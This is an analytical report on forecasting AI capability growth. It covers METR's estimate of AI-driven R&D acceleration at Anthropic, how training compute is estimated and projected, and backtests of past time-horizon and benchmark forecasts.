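| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised the team |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range arises because an index has no natural unit. If the tasks around a model's level are close together in difficulty, a small improvement lets the model solve many more of them, and whoever builds the index must choose how many points that improvement is worth. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

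METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken literally, that would mean progress at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI and 1.9 times with it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher there said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

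Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence could also be plausibly interpreted in several ways. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI, so readers must trust METR's judgment far more for the 80% figure than for the 1.9. METR has some independence because it takes no payment from AI companies, but they do give it access and tokens (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

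### Whether Anthropic caught up or accelerated again

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a simpler reading of METR's result, in which the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic might simply have scaled up RL a year later than OpenAI.

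Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough test. The speeds in this table use only the first and last model in each period.

| Developer | First and last model | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o1 | May to December 2024 | 23 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2025 to July 2026 | 12 |
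| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

The scores of OpenAI's standard models jumped when it introduced reasoning and then rose at a steady pace, with no second acceleration, which fits nostalgebraist's account. However, OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute per answer, improved at a rate of 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026. That rate is based on only two scores, each uncertain by about three points, so it isn't enough to determine which pace is right.

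Anthropic's record fits this explanation less well. The company had its own jump of 7.5 points in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model. Progress then slowed to about 9 points a year until Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brinsa reports that METR considered this slow period a possible reason the later increase looks so large.

The combined trend across companies can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate increased from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. The record ECI score behaves similarly because it follows whichever company is ahead.

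Another possibility is a single jump in spring 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of model larger than its previous best. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, not AI assistance. The article describes a larger training run as another likely factor. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are compatible with one jump and no change in slope, but that the newer internal models in METR's data rule this out.

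dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a slope afterward 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this also matched the data quite well. If so, AI may be speeding up research at Anthropic, but a forecaster who extends the 1.9-fold trend would be treating part of a one-time gain as a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

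Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Let c be the yearly logarithmic growth of training compute and a that of algorithmic efficiency, so that effective compute grows at c + a. If c stays the same and the total doubles, algorithms must improve at 2(c + a) − c, which is faster than before by a factor of

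2 + c/a

Algorithmic progress would have to triple if compute and algorithms had contributed equally, or rise 2.5-fold if compute had contributed half as much as algorithms. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributed to it.

Cotra also assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so that algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. With experimental compute growing as before, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need to work about ten times as fast.

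In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. METR called the polls very loose evidence, and its developer trials had already shown that people judge their own speed-ups badly.

Kwa (2026) used data on Anthropic's code output, which was eight times as high per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality and no wordier, he calculated that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed.

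The result depends heavily on how much labor matters. Kwa's own timelines model puts the exponent on labor at about 0.2, compared with Cotra's 0.5. With the lower exponent, a 12-fold increase in labor would speed up algorithmic progress by only 12^0.2, or 1.6-fold, and overall progress by 1.3- to 1.4-fold. Labor would have to rise about 100-fold or more to double the pace of overall progress. So if Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace because of AI, either research depends more on labor than Kwa assumed or the AI systems contribute something that a count of hours leaves out, such as better choices of experiment.

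### What the episode implies about compute bottlenecks

The speed-up at Anthropic is also relevant to whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop that would drive this acceleration into three links: from capability to research labor, from labor to total research effort, and from effort back to capability.

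Davidson's view changed most on how capability translates into labor. AECI scores had risen by about as much as they ordinarily would in two years, and he would not have expected such a modest rise to add so much labor.

Davidson changed his mind less about whether labor can raise research effort without more compute. The pace of progress roughly doubled, apparently mostly because of AI, while training compute kept growing at its old rate. This counts against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. It does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible.

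It also does not show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Anthropic kept enlarging its training runs throughout the period, and some new methods may work only at larger scales. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Davidson's argument also implies that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up still has to explain it. If other inputs grew as before, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which also strengthens the feedback loop. The alternative is that hiring or experimental compute grew unusually fast. Published training compute figures can't rule this out because they leave out most experiments.

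Davidson therefore treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI research will be automated sooner and moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterward.

### Measures that favor checkable answers

AI progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task that forecasters measure. The three indices on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately worked to improve their models.

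Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, though the data were limited. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted conditions. The result fits the theory poorly, because software can check WeirdML's answers too. It suggests that the gains are concentrated on the kinds of tasks developers train their models on, which may be a narrower set than the tasks a computer can check.

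METR's finding about Anthropic has the same limit, since it concerns well-specified tasks. A model that completes more of them may still be no better at deciding which experiment to run next.

The speed-up could still be real. Programming is a large part of AI research, so faster progress at it could accelerate other work even if nothing else improved directly. OpenAI's pretraining loss is also a counterexample, because pretraining doesn't reward correct answers, but only a partial one, because OpenAI measures the loss on code. The concern applies mainly to forecasts that extend tenfold yearly growth in horizons to law, management or scientific judgment.

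### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are compatible, but they lead to different forecasts. RL, together with the longer reasoning it made useful, best fits the change in 2024. Better pretraining and AI assistance became plausible causes only in late 2025 or 2026.

| Main cause | What should happen to the pace | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| RL growing from a small base | Falls back toward the pre-2024 pace once RL takes a large share of compute | OpenAI slows before Anthropic |
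| Larger inference budgets | Falls when users stop paying more per task | Much slower progress at a fixed cost than at the highest cost |
| AI speeding up research | Stays high or keeps rising, until experimental compute runs short | Companies with the best internal models pull ahead without buying more chips |
| Training aimed at checkable tasks | Stays high on those tasks only | Little acceleration on new tests that require judgment |
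| Better pretraining | Stays high while loss keeps falling quickly | Gains on tasks that developers did not train for |

Cotra points out that if AI gave researchers a constant boost, the speed-up would fade, because faster progress would make new ideas harder to find sooner while the human workforce kept growing at its old rate. Progress would stay at twice its earlier pace only if AI helped more each year. If AI's help grew faster than needed to maintain that pace, the speed-up would compound, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

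On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's AECI score was rising by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the speed-up. Over the next 12 months, the score would rise by about 15 points if the pace returned to normal, 29 if it held and 58 if it doubled again. Epoch AI's intervals for the best models are only about six points wide, so a year of scores should be enough to distinguish these outcomes, provided that Anthropic discloses results for its internal models.

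## Whether the inputs can be measured and projected

Release dates are public, but the developers of leading closed models now rarely disclose how much compute they used. Forecasters therefore have to estimate past compute to work out how much it affects capability. They also have to project future compute, and errors in either step carry over into the capability forecast.

### Seven models with both measurements

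Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* but concluded that the public data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's records, which run to August 12, 2026, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

| Type of system | Compute and horizon | Compute only | Horizon only |
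|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The 19 closed systems without a compute estimate include every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose which systems to include and did not try to cover them all. METR has also tested a few open models for which Costa lists no horizon, including Qwen2 72B and DeepSeek's R1. A forecaster could therefore find somewhat more than seven models, but not the recent leading ones.

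Whether a model's compute figure is missing depends on its developer and release date, which also affect how long a horizon the model reaches with a given amount of compute. A fit to the models with known compute can therefore be wrong on average, as well as less precise. Suppose tenfold compute tripled the horizon until 2025 but has multiplied it by five since then, because of reinforcement learning. The fit would include no models from 2026, so it would find the threefold effect, possibly with a narrow confidence interval. For the next hundredfold increase in compute, it would predict 9-fold growth in the horizon instead of 25-fold.

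Adding open models can inflate the estimated elasticity, much as better algorithms inflated the slope of the forum regression. If the closed models had 100 times the training compute of the open models and methods three times as efficient, a true elasticity of 0.454 would be estimated as 0.56.

Costa also tested whether horizons from METR's two task suites belong on the same chart. Using seven models with results on both, Costa regressed the log of the new horizon on the log of the old one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor, so growth rates would be the same on both. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, tenfold growth on the old suite becomes 16-fold growth on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months. The horizon's elasticity with respect to compute also rises by about a fifth.

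Seven models are too few to measure the break precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 models with similar noise and spread of scores. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact. There is no independent series to check which suite gives the better growth rate, since METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in the audit.

### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

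Most compute figures in this field come from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains what the group does when a developer has not published a figure. If it knows the model's size and the amount of training text, it counts the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation includes only the parameters that are active for each token.

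The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s, each with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Assuming 30% utilization, Epoch AI estimates that training took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

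When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves of score against compute to models whose compute it knows, then finds the amount of compute that matches the scores of the developer's model. Forecasters can't use these estimates to study how compute affects capability, because the estimates are already based on an assumed relationship between the two, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analysis.

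Epoch AI gives each record one of three confidence ratings, each with a 90% range. The table's third column shows how far an error at the edge of that range would move a predicted horizon at an elasticity of 0.454. The last column shows the elasticity that a regression would produce if every model's compute estimate had errors of that size. Random errors in compute scatter the points sideways and make the fitted line too flat. This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to true compute and that true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude across the sample.

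| Rating | 90% range | Error in predicted horizon | Elasticity found (true value 0.454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold either way | 1.6-fold | 0.42 |
| Likely | 10-fold either way | 2.8-fold | 0.33 |
| Speculative | 31-fold either way | 4.8-fold | 0.25 |

Epoch AI cites GPT-4 as a typical speculative case because the estimate for it relies on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. Estimates for other closed models are also hard to reconcile. Mertens and colleagues used a figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run, that of xAI's later Grok 4.

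The database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, which covers any distinct phase of training that clearly starts from a pretrained model. A forecaster who uses only the main figure may therefore miss much of the reinforcement learning compute behind recent progress.

Analysts know more about the total compute that each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. Google DeepMind's interval is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not report how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years, in units of electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power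 grew about 17-fold in two years.

These totals include compute used to serve users. Research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024. If that share fell from two thirds to a half while the total grew 4.5-fold, compute for research and training grew only 3.4-fold.

### How often budgets are published

Nobody seems to have counted how often developers and evaluators publish the inference budgets behind their scores. Zhu's price study gives partial evidence on developers, since it had token counts for only 14 of 87 models. Some evaluators do better. AISI reports the token limits for its cyber tests, and Costa cites a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which controlled token budgets and measured cost. Costa lists undisclosed inference budgets among the private information that outside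 forecasters lack.

A score reported without its inference budget is hard to compare with later ones, because an unreported increase in the token limit can look like progress between models.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Part of that growth came from training runs getting about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow only about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

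Growth in the supply of chips is slower. The computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% in 2025. If their share was 25%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, they would be using all the world's compute in about three years. If the world's stock instead keeps tripling each year, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates it did in 2025, that would take just under five years.

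*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027 and the leading company's share will grow 1.5-fold a year, so that company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing power added each year would then grow only about 1.7-fold annually.

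Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw compute. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in compute. The inference figure comes from an index that also accounts for chip memory and the connections between chips, which affect how fast a model can generate tokens.

A forecaster who uses inference budgets needs the compute available for each task, which depends on the number of tasks as well as total capacity. If capacity grows 4.6-fold and the number of tasks doubles, each task can use 2.3 times as many tokens. At AISI's elasticity of 0.65, the horizon would lengthen 1.7-fold. If the number of tasks grows tenfold instead, the budget for each falls by more than half and the horizon shrinks by 40%. In May 2026, Epoch AI researchers found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so extra capacity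 may not increase the budget for each task.

### OpenAI's changing plans

Developers' spending plans look like the best guide to their future compute, but OpenAI's have changed quickly. In February 2026, the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion. In July, Hess (2026) reported a new projection of $750 billion by 2030 (*OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). According to Stan (2026), an investor presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion, 43% above February's (*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

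To estimate growth from a spending total, a forecaster has to spread it over the years. If the totals cover 2026 to 2030 and spending starts at $50 billion in 2026, roughly what OpenAI has committed to, spending would have to grow about 45% a year for the total to reach $600 billion, or 65% a year for it to reach $856 billion. Dean projects that the cost of an H100-equivalent will fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027, or about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would grow 2.0-fold a year under the smaller plan or 2.3-fold under the larger one.

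Both rates are far below the fourfold growth of 2024 and 2025. If serving users took a rising share of compute, R&D compute would grow even more slowly than these rates. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues used projections reported in September 2025, before any of these revisions, so its date for the slowdown needs updating.

### Will longer lead times slow scaling?

Even a developer with enough money has to wait for chips, buildings and power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in September 2025 that these waits grow with the size of the investment and will slow the growth of compute. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months. A large data center takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. An investment of about $300 billion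 might need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

Long build times slow the growth of compute more when returns are uncertain. Few investors will pay for a thousandfold increase in compute before seeing what a tenfold increase earns. They are more likely to invest in stages, seeing how the resulting models sell before paying for the next stage. As each stage takes longer to build, they get the sales results later.

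The best guess in the article was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, although a later passage implies eight months. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If it took one year longer, growth would fall to 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030 if the existing trend continued, but around 2035 with longer lead times.

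Some of these delays may be avoidable. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. With better benchmarks, investors might also be able to judge what a model is worth before anyone deploys it. Epoch AI thought that even if total compute grew more slowly, developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total.

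By late 2026, the predicted slowdown had not appeared in spending by the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated in November that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth behind the original argument. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These figures don't refute the argument, because companies planned much of that capacity years earlier and the longest waits apply to investments that nobody has yet made.

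Long-range projections of supply have even wider ranges. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip supply would allow a training run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030. At an elasticity of 0.454, that 50-fold range in compute becomes a sixfold range in the horizon. If experimental compute varies by the same factor and drives algorithmic progress, the range in the horizon is about 32-fold.

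### What uncertain compute growth does to a forecast

The parameters that Whitfill and colleagues use imply a combined elasticity of about 0.89 between R&D compute and the horizon, counting the effect of experiments on algorithms. If R&D compute grows by a factor G each year and e is the combined elasticity, then

doubling time in months = 12 / (e × log₂ G)

The table applies this to a starting horizon of 27 hours, METR's highest reading for a public model in November 2026.

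| Yearly growth in R&D compute | Horizon doubling time | Horizon after two years | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14 months | 92 hours | 36 months |
| 2.5-fold | 10 months | 137 hours | 27 months |
| 3-fold | 9 months | 189 hours | 22 months |
| 4-fold | 7 months | 314 hours | 18 months |
| 5-fold | 6 months | 467 hours | 15 months |

The available projections are consistent with any of these growth rates. The resulting doubling times differ by a factor of 2.3. Date-based doubling times on METR's newer suite vary about as much, from 89 to 196 days depending on the first year of the fit, so using compute has not made the forecast more precise. The forecaster also still has to choose a starting year for comparing past horizon growth with past compute growth.

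Errors in the elasticity matter less than errors in projected compute growth. Suppose the elasticity is uncertain by 20% in either direction, and compute growth could be anywhere from twofold to fivefold, which is 40% either side of the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If the two errors are independent, the horizon's growth rate is uncertain by about 45%. Halving the uncertainty in the elasticity would reduce that only to 41%, while halving the uncertainty in compute growth would reduce it to 28%.

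No row reproduces the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, so for the next year or two the model's error may be larger than the error in its inputs.

### When compute is worth using despite the errors

Projecting compute improves on extrapolating from release dates only if the projection is more accurate than assuming compute will keep growing at its old rate. Suppose compute and the horizon have both grown fourfold a year, the horizon grows in proportion to compute, and a forecaster expects compute growth to slow to twofold a year. Over two years, the date-based forecast is 16-fold growth in the horizon, and the compute-based forecast is fourfold growth.

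| Actual yearly growth in compute | Actual horizon growth over two years | Date-based forecast | Compute-based forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 4 times too high | Correct |
| 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 2 times too high | 2 times too low |
| 4-fold | 16-fold | Correct | 4 times too low |

The compute-based forecast will be more accurate than extending the old trend only if more than half of the expected slowdown, measured on a logarithmic scale, happens.

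Even a perfect projection of compute may not be enough, because the forecaster also has to know how much past progress depended on compute. For example, half of the horizon's growth might have continued regardless of compute. In that case, if compute growth fell to twofold, the date-based forecast would be too high by a factor of two, and the strictly proportional forecast would be too low by the same factor.

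Over the next year or so, compute is fairly predictable from companies' building projects and chip orders. But its growth is also less likely to have moved far from the old rate in that time, so knowing it adds little to a forecast based on release dates. The possible benefit is larger over five years or more, when a slowdown would have time to accumulate, but projections that far ahead are uncertain. OpenAI revised its own by 43% within months.

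Forecasters don't need to project compute when the question specifies how it will grow. For example, a government might ask what would happen if a treaty cut compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. A compute-based model gives a range of effects, depending on what share of AI progress requires more compute, while extrapolating from release dates gives no estimate.

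## How forecasts of each kind have performed

Only one published study seems to have tested training compute and release dates as predictors on the same set of models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and predicting the performance of newer ones.

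### Compute against release date

Two of the six methods go straight from the input to the benchmark score, using an S-curve in either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of capability:

capability = c · input + d

score = σ(e · capability + f)

That measure is either the single factor that best summarizes a model's benchmark results, as in Ruan and colleagues' work, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers.

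Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points for frontier models. A model counts as frontier if no earlier model had beaten it or, for forecasts based on compute, if no model with less compute had beaten it.

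| Route to the benchmark score | Error from training compute | Error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the benchmark factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release dates were more accurate than those based on compute on both two-step routes, but slightly less accurate on the direct one. In a separate test on all the models, not just the frontier, compute forecasts had an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release-date forecasts. Developers often release small and large models in the same month, so release dates can't be used to tell them apart. Among record-setting models, compute and release date rise together, and the date also reflects improvements in training methods.

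The frontier result is weaker than the table suggests. The definition of the frontier depends on the input, so the two columns do not cover exactly the same models. There were few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. That is too short for compute growth to leave its trend, so the backtest can't show which input would do better in a slowdown. The backtest also used the models' estimated compute, which a real forecaster would have to project, and the compute figures covered only pretraining.

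### Predictions for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues based their actual forecasts on release dates and Elo ratings because developers no longer disclosed training compute for most frontier models. They made one set of forecasts for a simple agent, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run, and another for the best public agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 62% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with the best public agent, compared with about 33% with the simple one.

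| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

SWE-bench Verified allows the clearest check. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. That was about the best score at the turn of the year, so the 87% forecast was roughly six points too high. The forecast for simple agents was much too low. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 67.6% with a minimal agent, about 14 points above the forecast for eight months later. That agent may have had different limits from those in the study, so the comparison is not exact.

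The gap between simple and elaborate agents shrank, probably because developers had trained newer models to plan, use tools and check their work without special software. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves mostly to models from before this change, and they warned that reasoning models might improve faster than they predicted.

Their forecasts also depend heavily on the agent. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and the simple agent to do so in January 2028, 22 months later. Forecasters rarely state an inference budget with their dates, so this is about the closest thing on record to a scored forecast from inference budgets.

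Scoring the Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts fairly would require new runs with the original agents. Even then, the RE-Bench forecast would be hard to refute, because its 95% interval for the date when agents match human experts runs from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Cotra's 24 hours and METR's 27

A capability forecast can be wrong because an input grew at an unexpected rate, because that input produced more or less capability than expected, or because the evaluator changed the test. A forecast that extrapolates by date uses time as its input, so it can be wrong only because capability improved faster or slower per year than expected or because the test changed.

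On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. An informal poll of about a dozen METR staff gave similar odds, with an average probability of 68% for more than 16 hours and 29% for more than 32.

Five weeks later, METR published its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. After METR corrected a statistical mistake in early March, the estimate was about 12 hours. Anthropic had released the model only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. On March 5, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

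The longest horizon Kinniment and colleagues reported in November was 27 hours. At face value, the January forecast was nearly exact and the March revision was almost four times too high. METR's report came out six weeks before the end of the year, and at the pace METR measured, the horizon would grow only about 30% more in that time.

But the 27-hour reading comes from newer and harder tasks than those in the suite METR was using when Cotra made the forecast. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the older suite, so that suite could have shown whether the horizon had passed Cotra's lower figure of 15 hours, but not whether it had reached the median. Most of the human times for the newer tasks are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If they contain an error as large as the one ErnestScribbler tested on the older suite,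 the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which extends beyond Cotra's middle range at both ends.

A rough conversion between the suites changes the result. If horizons on the new tasks have doubled every 3.6 months for the past year, the best model of November 2025 would have had a horizon of about 2.7 hours on them. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the older suite. This suggests that horizons are about twice as long on the older suite, so 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to about 54 on the old ones. The January median would then be too low by a factor of 2.3, and the March guess too high by a factor of 1.9. The conversion is weak because it relies on one model, but we can't tell which forecast was better without some such assumption.

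Cotra also doubted that anyone could measure a horizon of 100 hours. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among people, but teams routinely split a month-long software project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, and its measured horizon would depend mainly on how the evaluator chose the tasks. METR tries to avoid this by excluding work that people could easily split, such as a thousand separate mathematics problems.

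### Expectations based on reinforcement learning

At the start of 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August, though this was not a median prediction. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 3.5 times shorter.

Developers did scale up RL greatly, and several trained models much larger than GPT-4, but the extra compute brought a smaller gain than the argument implied, at least at first. METR's time-horizon estimates passed eight hours in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, about six months later than forecast.

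Shortly before GPT-5 came out, the same forecaster extrapolated the faster trend of 2024–2025 and predicted a horizon of 2.75 hours. That was about 20% above METR's estimate. Excluding failures caused by faults in the test setup raises the estimate to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly what was forecast. The forecast based on dates was far more accurate than the one based on RL, but it was also easier to make because the lead time was weeks instead of months.

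After GPT-5's release, ryan_greenblatt lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15% and expected time horizons to double every 170 days. On that trend, the best model would have had a time horizon of 4.8 hours six months later. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours.

About half of that miss came from changes to the test. In the meantime, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and revised other parts of the suite. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to about 3.5 hours. Starting from the revised estimate, a doubling time of 170 days gives 7.4 hours for February, which is within METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours).

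Another forecaster expected capability progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of training compute, but it did not slow in 2026. RL compute may have kept growing much faster than total compute, in which case the forecaster misjudged its growth. Or its growth may have slowed while better pretraining or AI assistance with research made up the difference, in which case the forecaster was wrong to assume that capability progress would slow with it. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because developers don't publish their RL compute.

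### AI 2027 and the models with AI feedback

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combined a forecast of compute with growing AI assistance in research. It predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. In August the best scores were about 75% and 60%. The SWE-bench record had been about 64% when the scenario came out, so it rose by roughly half as many points as predicted. Pimpale and colleagues, forecasting from release dates, expected a score similar to 85% about half a year later than *AI 2027* did, and were closer.

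The miss more likely came from misjudging how quickly compute and better methods would raise benchmark scores than from a wrong compute forecast. The milestones came only a few months after publication, too soon for an error in projected compute growth to matter much.

Revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's forecast. The scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd also cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, so developments it placed a year after publication would have taken 13 to 17 months. Running somewhat behind the scenario is not much of a failure, because it described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median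 dates were later.

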